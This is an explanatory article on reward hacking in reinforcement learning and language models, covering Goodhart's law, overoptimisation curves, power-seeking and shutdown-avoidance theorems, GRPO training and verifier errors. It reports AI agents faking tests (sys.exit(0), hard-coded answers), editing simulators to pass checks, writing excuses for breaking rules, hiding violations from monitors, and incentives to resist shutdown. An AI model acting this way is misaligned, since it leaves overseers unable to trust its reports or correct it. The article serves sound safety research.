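The potential affects how quickly the agent learns. If it equals the true value of each state under the best policy, the agent barely has to look beyond its next step. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that these bonuses have the same effect on Q-learning as using the potentials as the starting Q-values. They give the agent a first guess, which its experience then corrects.

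By the theorem, the bonus doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot gives a clean floor a potential of 1 and a dirty floor 0. The bonus is then 0.9 for cleaning, −1 for tipping the dirt back out and −0.1 for each step on which the floor stays clean. The discounted bonuses add up to 0 whether the robot cleans once or keeps cleaning and tipping in a loop. If the underlying reward still gives 1 for each load of dirt, the loop is still worth 5.26 and cleaning once is worth 1.

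*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on bonuses that are simpler than potential-based ones but can change which policy is best. This is reasonable if someone watches the robot and can adjust the bonuses before the robot does any damage.

### Can designers just fix the reward?

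Most of these failures look like ordinary bugs, and designers fixed several of them. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) reports that after the researchers repaired the wall sensor task, R2D3 learned to stack the blocks properly. Popov's arm eventually stacked its bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

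This works when somebody can see the failure and undo its effects. Anyone who watches the game can see that a boat is going in circles, and restarting the race does no harm. The owner of a robot that empties dirt onto the carpet will notice within minutes and can clean it up.

A hacked reward looks like success, so the problem can't be detected from the reward alone. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a program, produced by simulated evolution, that learned to land aircraft. It received a perfect score by creating forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's numbers and registered as zero. Someone who checked only the score could have approved a controller that would wreck a real plane. Other failures are hard to recognise even for people who watch closely. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users. It could earn a high reward by giving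 better directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach, and the nudging might look like good service.

A patch can also fail. The same list describes a researcher who wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to copy slowly in the test and quickly everywhere else. He then randomised the test's inputs so that the programs could not easily detect it. They evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some passed by chance. These programs evolved by mutation and selection instead of reinforcement learning, but both methods favour whatever passes the test.

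Fixing failures one at a time is therefore a sound approach for a simulated arm or a video game, where researchers can make as many attempts as they need. It works much less well when the first failure could do serious or permanent harm. A reward that worked for one agent also isn't guaranteed to work for the next, because a more capable agent may find a flaw that earlier ones missed. Designers must also still be able to change the reward, which they couldn't count on if an agent had learned to interfere with it.

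## Why can a flawed reward do more harm in a more capable agent?

A flaw in a reward does little harm until an agent finds it. A more capable agent can try more policies, predict their results better or control its actions more precisely, so it is more likely to find a policy that exploits the flaw. Experiments in simulators and with language models have shown this. The argument that reward hacking could end in catastrophe rests on theorems whose assumptions real agents may not meet.

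### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The economist Charles Goodhart published an early version in 1975, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996. They use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which separates four ways for a measure to fail. Suppose the measure is a score for written answers:

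- Regressional: the score is true quality plus random error, so the highest-scoring answers are partly just lucky.
- Extremal: the score works for ordinary answers but not for extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a point, after which extra length adds nothing.
- Causal: the score goes along with quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
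- Adversarial: the agent deliberately manipulates the score.

If random error is the only flaw in a reward, optimising it usually still improves quality, but by less than the score rises. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better in quality, and one that scores 6 points above is 3 points better. Quality still rises with the score, so a fall in quality must have some cause other than random error.

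*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward in such a case as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature. Suppose 50% of a language model's answers are useless, 45% are good and 5% are wrong but flattering. The reward r is 0 for a useless answer, 0.5 for a good one and 1 for a flattering one. Reward and quality are then strongly correlated, at about 0.7. Training with strength k multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(kr), then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%.

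| Strength of optimisation, k | Average reward | Good answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 58% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 6% | 94% |

Mild optimisation improves the answers because it mostly removes useless ones, but strong optimisation of the same reward makes the answers much worse, even though the reward looked like a good guide at first.

### Larger agents and sudden failures

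Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do worse under a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored the agents on a separate true reward.

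| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
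| COVID | No weight on political cost | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to join a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there.

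An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the reward. If 20 cars share a 3-kilometre road and merging slows them all to 15 metres per second, each journey takes 200 seconds. If one car stays put, the other 19 can drive at 20 metres per second. The average speed rises to 19 metres per second, and 19 of the journeys take only 150 seconds. But if the stranded car waits for an hour, the average journey takes over 320 seconds.

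Pan and colleagues also varied other abilities. When they gave an agent finer control over its car's acceleration, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. Longer training in *Riverraid* first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the COVID task, the agent's true reward fell slightly when more testing gave it better information about infections.

Some of these failures depend on a debatable choice of true objective. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because the public might resent restrictions when few people were visibly ill. The larger insulin agents gave patients safer treatment, but at a higher cost. Greater ability sometimes helped. In *Riverraid*, larger networks flew better under a reward for surviving without shooting, which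 also earned them more of the game's ordinary points.

The sudden changes are the more worrying result because tests on smaller agents gave little warning of them. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. On at least one task, each detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

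### The curve of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as training continues. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the true quality of the language model's answers.

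They measured how far training had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. With PPO, true quality followed the curve

R = d(a − b log d)

where R is the improvement over the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, R is 2.6 at d = 5 and peaks at 3.1 near d = 10. It falls to 2.0 at d = 20 and reaches zero near d = 28. Any further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

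Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a. In this example, reducing b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak to about d = 20 and raises it to 5.0, so with a modestly better reward model, training continues to help for much longer.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With this method, true quality followed d(a − bd), with different values of a and b. They chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

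Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, which seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues. The larger model started out better and gained less from training, but the true quality of both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. Pan and colleagues' traffic networks learned from scratch, so a larger one could find policies that a smaller one could not. Both language models were already competent before this training, which may be why size mattered less than how far training moved them. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

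The curve describes learned reward models, not defined rewards. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers become less like the reward model's training data. A program that checks a sum has no training data, so its flaws need not produce the same curve. The experiment also left out any difference between people's judgements and what they really want. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curve might not hold for models that could.

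Later experiments have broadly supported the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

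Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. In their mathematical model, the improvement in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ measures how much quality varies between answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1%, 600 comparisons give a logarithm of about 2.6, so moving the policy further than K = 2.6 does not raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the corresponding figure is 8.7. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the greatest possible improvement only from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

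An experiment tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and much smaller reward models trained on its choices. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak in true quality grew roughly in line with √log M. The experiment selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model and did not train a new policy, so the result still needs testing with a trained policy and human judgments.

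### How much must a safe reward specify?

None of these failures was a disaster, and in most cases the designers could have corrected the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a fixed reward would lead a sufficiently capable agent to cause a disaster. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. Such rewards are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

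They define catastrophe by comparing two levels of performance, measured on the true reward:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. An untrained robot would probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was.
- The primordial value is the best expected result when a very capable agent maximises a reward that contains no information about what the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange the world in some arbitrary way.

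Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value far above it. They set a safety threshold between the two and count performance below it as catastrophic. By this definition, a capable agent with the wrong reward can be far worse than a useless one.

In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on few outages and on passing regular simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety systems shut off equipment when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. The agent raises those limits, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid now risks a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule out this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

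Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the true reward the agent's reward must contain if the agent's expected performance is to reach the safety threshold T:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

Here B is a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about is averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the largest of these averages.

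Suppose that T is 0.5, B is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The expression in brackets is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33. Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits. Roughly speaking, the reward has to identify safe outcomes, but the agent probably can't reach any given one, so the reward must identify about a million of them for the agent to have a good chance of reaching one.

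That is only about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short book's text, so this case would not be hopeless. But the figure depends almost entirely on p. If p is one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think the coding agent's case would be much worse, because an outcome is a record of everything the agent later observes. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real task.

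They also prove that a poor reward can still be useful if the agent optimises it gently. Let P₀ be a starting policy that picks at random among the best uninformed policies. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

k × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from P₀

which leads to the same weighting by e^(kr) as in the example of the flattering answers. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some reward within that limit and some strength k above zero for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only further condition is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already limit optimisation with KL penalties and by stopping training early. But the theorem gives no way to find the right k, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny.

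### Do the assumptions hold?

The main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the reward of one gives no information about the reward of another. This is false for many outcomes. For example, two histories of an energy grid that differ only by one spelling mistake in a log file are equally good, so learning the reward of one would reveal the reward of the other.

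Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in a group have the same reward, but different groups are still independent. The bound has the same form, except that p now describes how attainable a whole group is. They argue that p may stay tiny, because if one outcome is unattainable, similar ones probably are too.

This argument is weaker for broad groups. If a designer could describe a group such as "the grid runs much as it does now", and the agent could nearly always achieve it, p would be close to 1 and the bound in the example would fall to a few bits. The main question is whether anyone can describe such a group precisely enough that an agent can't find a harmful outcome inside it, and the theorem doesn't answer that.

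The designer also has to set the reward permanently before the agent learns about its environment. In practice, people can watch an agent and correct its reward, and an agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues see this as a possible solution and leave it to future research. Such oversight works only while people can still make corrections in time.

Finally, the theorem's agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected reward. Most agents today are neural networks that developers train for a limited time and then use without further learning. Like the PPO policy in the corridor, such a network may not compare future rewards when it acts. According to the paper, researchers still need to work out when such agents are safe.

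### Would most rewards make an agent avoid shutdown?

Designers who plan to correct a flawed reward will want to be able to switch the agent off. Some researchers have long argued that a capable agent would resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it could achieve little afterwards. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have replied that such fears come from imagining machines with human instincts. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, without assuming anything about instincts.

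Suppose an agent can shut down immediately or move to a junction, from which it can go to any of three other end states. Once it reaches an end state, including shutdown, it stays there and receives that state's reward at every step. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, the best policy is to go to whichever end state has the highest reward. Each of the four has an equal chance of being the highest, so the best policy avoids shutdown three times in four. With 100 end states, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

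A myopic agent has no such tendency, because it compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing at the junction, and each is higher half the time.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. An agent in shutdown has no choices, so it averages a reward of 1/2. An agent at the junction can choose the best of three, which has an expected reward of 3/4. An agent that goes to the junction is therefore seeking power in this sense, even though none of the rewards was for having power.

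The theorem holds even if the rewards aren't random. With any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6. Turner and colleagues show that for any set of rewards, at least half of the ways to rearrange them favour avoiding a given end state when others are available. They apply this to *Pac-Man*, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and surviving leaves thousands of possibilities open. For most rewards, including ones unrelated to the game's score, it is best to avoid the ghost.

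Seeking power isn't always the best policy, however. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of rewards. Power depends on the average return over all rewards, so an action can lead to more power and still be optimal for only a minority of them.

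### Objections to the power-seeking theorem

Designers do not choose rewards at random. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that what is true of most possible rewards may therefore not be true of the few that a careful person would write. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to write good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful ways of seeking power.

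With a discount factor of 0.9, a cleaning robot that earns a reward of 1 for each step with a clean floor can expect a return of 10 if it keeps working, and nothing more if someone switches it off. Its designer chose that reward deliberately, but it still makes shutdown a loss. A reward of more than 10 for being switched off would only give the robot a reason to get switched off. Most rewards that make an agent useful will therefore favour staying on, unless the designer treats shutdown as a special case.

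An agent might avoid shutdown without trying to take over the world. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that he would find money useful but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that an agent would permanently disempower humanity, one would have to show that its desire for power outweighed everything else it valued, and the theorem does not show this. Thorstad also objects to models in which an agent is clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. This objection is less persuasive, because an agent could understand the moral reasons and still not act on them. He anticipates that reply and answers that it needs its own argument.

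The theorem also covers only optimal policies, in environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe completely. Real agents rarely find optimal policies and usually see only part of their environment. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices. If three of four end states lie beyond the junction, more goals will lead such an agent there than to shutdown, even if it often makes mistakes.

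Turner now has serious reservations about the theorem. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of it, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think it gives a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In training, a reward changes how an agent behaves, but the agent doesn't necessarily adopt it as a goal. He considers the later work on redirecting an agent's choices more realistic.

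This is a strong objection to applying the theorem to a policy trained with PPO, which may have learned habits or goals quite different from its reward. The objection is much weaker for a decision-time planner. A reward like the cleaning robot's gives such a planner a reason to prevent being switched off, provided it can foresee the shutdown, looks far enough ahead and has a way to prevent it.

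## What happens when language models are trained on defined rewards?

Developers can train a language model on a defined reward whenever a program can check its answers. The model is the policy, and it writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It receives the reward only when the answer is complete. This training has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, but it has also taught some of them to pass tests without solving the problems the tests were meant to check.

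### DeepSeek-R1 and its reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually detailed account of such training in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples before using reinforcement learning. The researchers skipped that step for a model called R1-Zero because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

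R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for layout. To judge accuracy in mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, which required the model to put its answer in a set format, such as inside a box. For programming tasks, a program ran the model's code on prepared tests. The layout part required the model to write its reasoning between special markers before giving its answer. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

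The researchers chose not to use a reward model for these tasks because they had found that language models learn to exploit reward models during large-scale training, as one would expect from Gao and colleagues' curve.

### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. Like PPO, it makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, but it has no critic. For a language model, the critic would usually be about as large as the model itself, and it would have to predict from a half-written answer whether the finished one will be right. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question:

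1. The model writes a group of answers. R1-Zero wrote 16 per question.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out they are. This gives each answer's advantage.
5. It adjusts the network so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

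For an answer with score rᵢ in a group of G answers, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose a model writes four answers to a programming problem, and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two answers that passed get an advantage of +1 and the two that failed get −1. If one of the passing answers just stores the expected outputs for the tested inputs and would fail on any others, it still gets +1, and the model becomes more likely to write programs like it.

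Rare successes have a larger effect. If only one of 16 answers passes, its advantage is about +3.9, while each of the others gets about −0.26. A model can therefore learn a lot from one lucky pass on a hard problem, whether the answer solved the problem or cheated. If all 16 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Each answer has a single advantage, which applies to all of its text. If an answer contains a mistaken step but still comes out right, training makes that step more likely along with the rest of the answer.

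GRPO also uses PPO's clipping and a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. In R1-Zero's training, the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's drift from its starting point, but could not limit the total drift over 10,400 steps.

### What the training achieved

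R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both final scores are above the average for human competitors.

The model's answers also became much longer during training. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when it went back over a step. The researchers had not rewarded length or checking. Answers that contained more working were presumably right more often, so the reward for accuracy reinforced both.

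Guo and colleagues conclude that the original model already had much of this potential, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power brought it out. AlphaZero started from random play, whereas R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code, so reinforcement learning had to make good reasoning more frequent rather than create it from nothing.

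R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, the researchers first trained on thousands of readable examples. They also added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance. No program could check whether R1 was helpful or harmless, so they used reward models for those qualities. They used them only in the last 400 steps of training because more steps could lead to reward hacking, whereas R1-Zero had trained on defined rewards for 10,400 steps.

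Defined rewards also had limits. R1 improved little at software engineering because tests of large programs took too long to run on a large scale. The researchers had no reliable checker for tasks such as writing.

### When the checker is wrong

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that looks only at final answers gives the same reward to a valid proof and to a made-up argument that ends in the same number. Other checkers accept wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, mention models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Many learned to list each example's label instead. The checker tested only whether the labels were right, so it accepted the lists.

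Moya and colleagues worked out how such errors affect training. The model is rewarded for every answer the checker accepts, correct or not. Suppose the checker at first accepts 60% of the model's answers, and 10% of those accepted are wrong. After more training, it accepts 80%, and 40% of those accepted are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 54% to 48%.

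Wrong answers that the checker accepts can become a larger share of a model's answers during training, but they don't always. Rewarding them makes similar answers more likely, and this effect gets stronger as they become more common. What the model learns from correct answers may also encourage or discourage these errors.

They also proved that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every question, answer and score and all the model's internal numbers. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers. To detect the errors, somebody has to check a sample of the accepted answers in another way. When the researchers did this and used the results to correct the training, a language model made fewer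 accepted errors and gave more correct answers.

Some checkers can confirm one kind of answer but not another. For example, running some tests can show that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models to judge whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward b, because the checker could not refute it. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed.

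If the model finds such an input with probability p, reporting a bug earns pr on average, so honesty earns more than calling the buggy program correct when pr is greater than b. One model started with p at 0.735. With both rewards at 1, it would earn an average of 0.735 for trying to prove a bug and 1 for calling a buggy program correct. The reward for a proven bug would have to be above 1.36 for honesty to earn more.

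Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with pr above b ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, but runs with pr below b usually did, unless the model got better at honest answers quickly enough to prevent this. Too large a reward caused the opposite error. When pr was three times b, both models that judged programs called about half of the correct ones buggy. In one of the logic settings, a simple classifier that read the network's internal activity could still pick out the right answer after the model had stopped giving it, so training had not removed the information the model needed to answer honestly.

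### How often do models cheat?

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a collection of reward hacks by the leading models of the time. Citing this collection, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable.

In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the finding is right, a capable model need not cheat often.

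Tests of cheating do not show how often models cheat in ordinary use, where the opportunities may be fewer or different. They also leave out cheating the testers failed to notice. A model that can solve a task honestly has less to gain from cheating, so a low rate of cheating may partly reflect skill.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often models cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers gave seven models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of the models cheated, in 88% of runs overall, while two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. The researchers then added one sentence saying which had priority. No model cheated in the next 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

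That result is encouraging because it shows that all seven models could handle the conflict honestly. It also means that the same model could have a rate of 88% in a test with ambiguous instructions and 0% in one with clear instructions. The ambiguous case still matters because developers can't foresee every conflict between a rule and a measure of success.

### Does cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may start to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied this in programming environments that the company had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7. One hack was to call sys.exit(0), which stops a program and reports success, so a test can appear to pass without having run. Models that learned such hacks then misbehaved in much broader ways. Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hacking can lead models to sabotage research.

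Anthropic found three remedies that worked: preventing the hacks, training on more varied data, and changing the instructions during training. The last, called inoculation prompting, involves telling the model that the hack is acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes the study as reporting that this greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on every evaluation.

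A model that hacks a test against its instructions practises disobedience as well as hacking, so giving it permission to hack removes the practice in disobedience. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had tried a similar method in four settings. For example, they told a model during training to hard-code the answers to a set of tests, then removed the instruction. The model then hard-coded answers less than one trained without the instruction.

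Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. In Harvard-affiliated research that Newsroom America covered in November 2026, 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a teammate's shortcut accepted, compared with 4% of agents that saw only legitimate work.

These agents had followed an example they read, and their networks had not changed. The effect should therefore be easier to undo than one from training, for instance by starting a fresh agent that hasn't seen the example. Still, a low cheating rate for a single agent is weak evidence of how a team of copies will behave once one of them has got away with cheating.

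Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, and this can pass on bad habits too. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, started from a model that tended to favour gambles and sometimes made up reasons why a rule against them did not apply. Three other models learned to do the same by imitating its answers. This could happen even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which either choice was allowed. A developer could therefore avoid reinforcement learning and still end up with a habit that reinforcement learning produced in another company's model.

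### Why penalties may not be enough

Training can reward an agent for breaking rules even when a monitor penalises every violation it detects. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 50% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks one. Success earns a reward of 1, and the monitor catches 10% of violations and deducts 2 for each. The agent then earns an average of 0.5 by following the rules and 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 by breaking one, so training will favour the violation.

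The expected penalty has to exceed the gain of 0.4 for the violation to lower the agent's average reward. The developer could raise the penalty above 4, or catch more than one violation in five. But if the agent then learns to hide its violations so well that the monitor catches only one in fifty, a penalty of 5 amounts to just 0.1 on average, and the violation raises the agent's average reward again. Larger penalties also do more damage when the monitor wrongly flags honest work.

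Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when breaking a safety rule increases reward, training favours an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle to get around, not as evidence of what the designers want. More training can then make the agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor. Separate training in good behaviour may not help, since an agent that can distinguish it from ordinary tasks can learn to obey the rules only during that training.

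The same incentive can reinforce bad arguments, even if nobody scores the reasoning. If an agent writes that a rule was not meant for this case, breaks the rule and succeeds, GRPO raises the probability of the whole text, including the excuse. The agents in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* wrote such excuses. Some called the tests "the source of truth", and some treated a prohibition as applying only to normal cases.

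Penalties may also change which violations occur. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) compares the net reward from open and hidden cheating. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1, the effort of cheating reduces this by 0.05, and hiding it reduces it by another 0.1. With no penalty, open cheating earns 0.95 and hidden cheating 0.85, so the agent has no reason to hide. Then suppose that a detected cheat loses its reward, and that the monitor catches 90% of open cheats but only 20% of hidden ones. Open cheating now earns 0.05 on average and hidden cheating 0.65. The agent does better by hiding its cheating than by stopping, so the developer sees much less cheating even though the agent still cheats.

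If the task can't be solved honestly, an agent that gives up earns nothing, so hidden cheating is its best option. The developer could reward it for reporting that it is stuck. In this example, the reward would have to be at least 0.65, which might lead the agent to report that it is stuck on tasks it could have solved with some effort. Hochberg also considers removing the reward for both open and hidden cheating, for example by repairing the test, but the developer has to know about the flaw first.

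Experiments have produced the same shift. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target number. The model had to return both a solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, or by deleting the check that stopped it from using a number twice. A monitor could detect only the first method.

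The model used fake tests in most of its answers when there was no penalty. Adding a penalty stopped this completely, but the model deleted the check in about 26% of its answers instead. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, looked for similar behaviour outside programming. They took real regulations, removed the corrections that had closed loopholes, and rewarded a model in a simulation for doing well under the old rules. Although nobody asked it to look for these loopholes, the model rediscovered 61% of them. Larger penalties only slowed the search. But the model also found 54% when they sampled many answers from it before this training, so it already had most of this ability.

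Penalties work much better when the monitor detects every violation. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model on simulated office tasks whose instructions stated limits, such as a maximum number of paid requests to an outside service. The reward measured useful work accurately but did not account for the limits. Only a quarter of the training tasks let the model earn more reward by breaking a limit, but on one task the trained model did so in 97.9% of its attempts.

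Shen's simulator recorded every violation, and the agent could not alter the record. When the penalty for any violation was 1 point, the model became more capable and more obedient. On 32 new tasks of a different kind, it finished the work without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model trained without the penalty. The penalty only partly corrected a model that had already learned to break the rules. Penalties are therefore reasonable where software can log every relevant action, but risky when the monitor has to judge what an agent is doing.

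Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor without penalising the answers it flags. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to the model. Training on a flagged answer changes only one of the sets. Training on other answers changes both. After training, the developer deletes the set that learned from the flagged answers. Because the monitor never affects the reward, an answer earns the same reward whether or not it is flagged.

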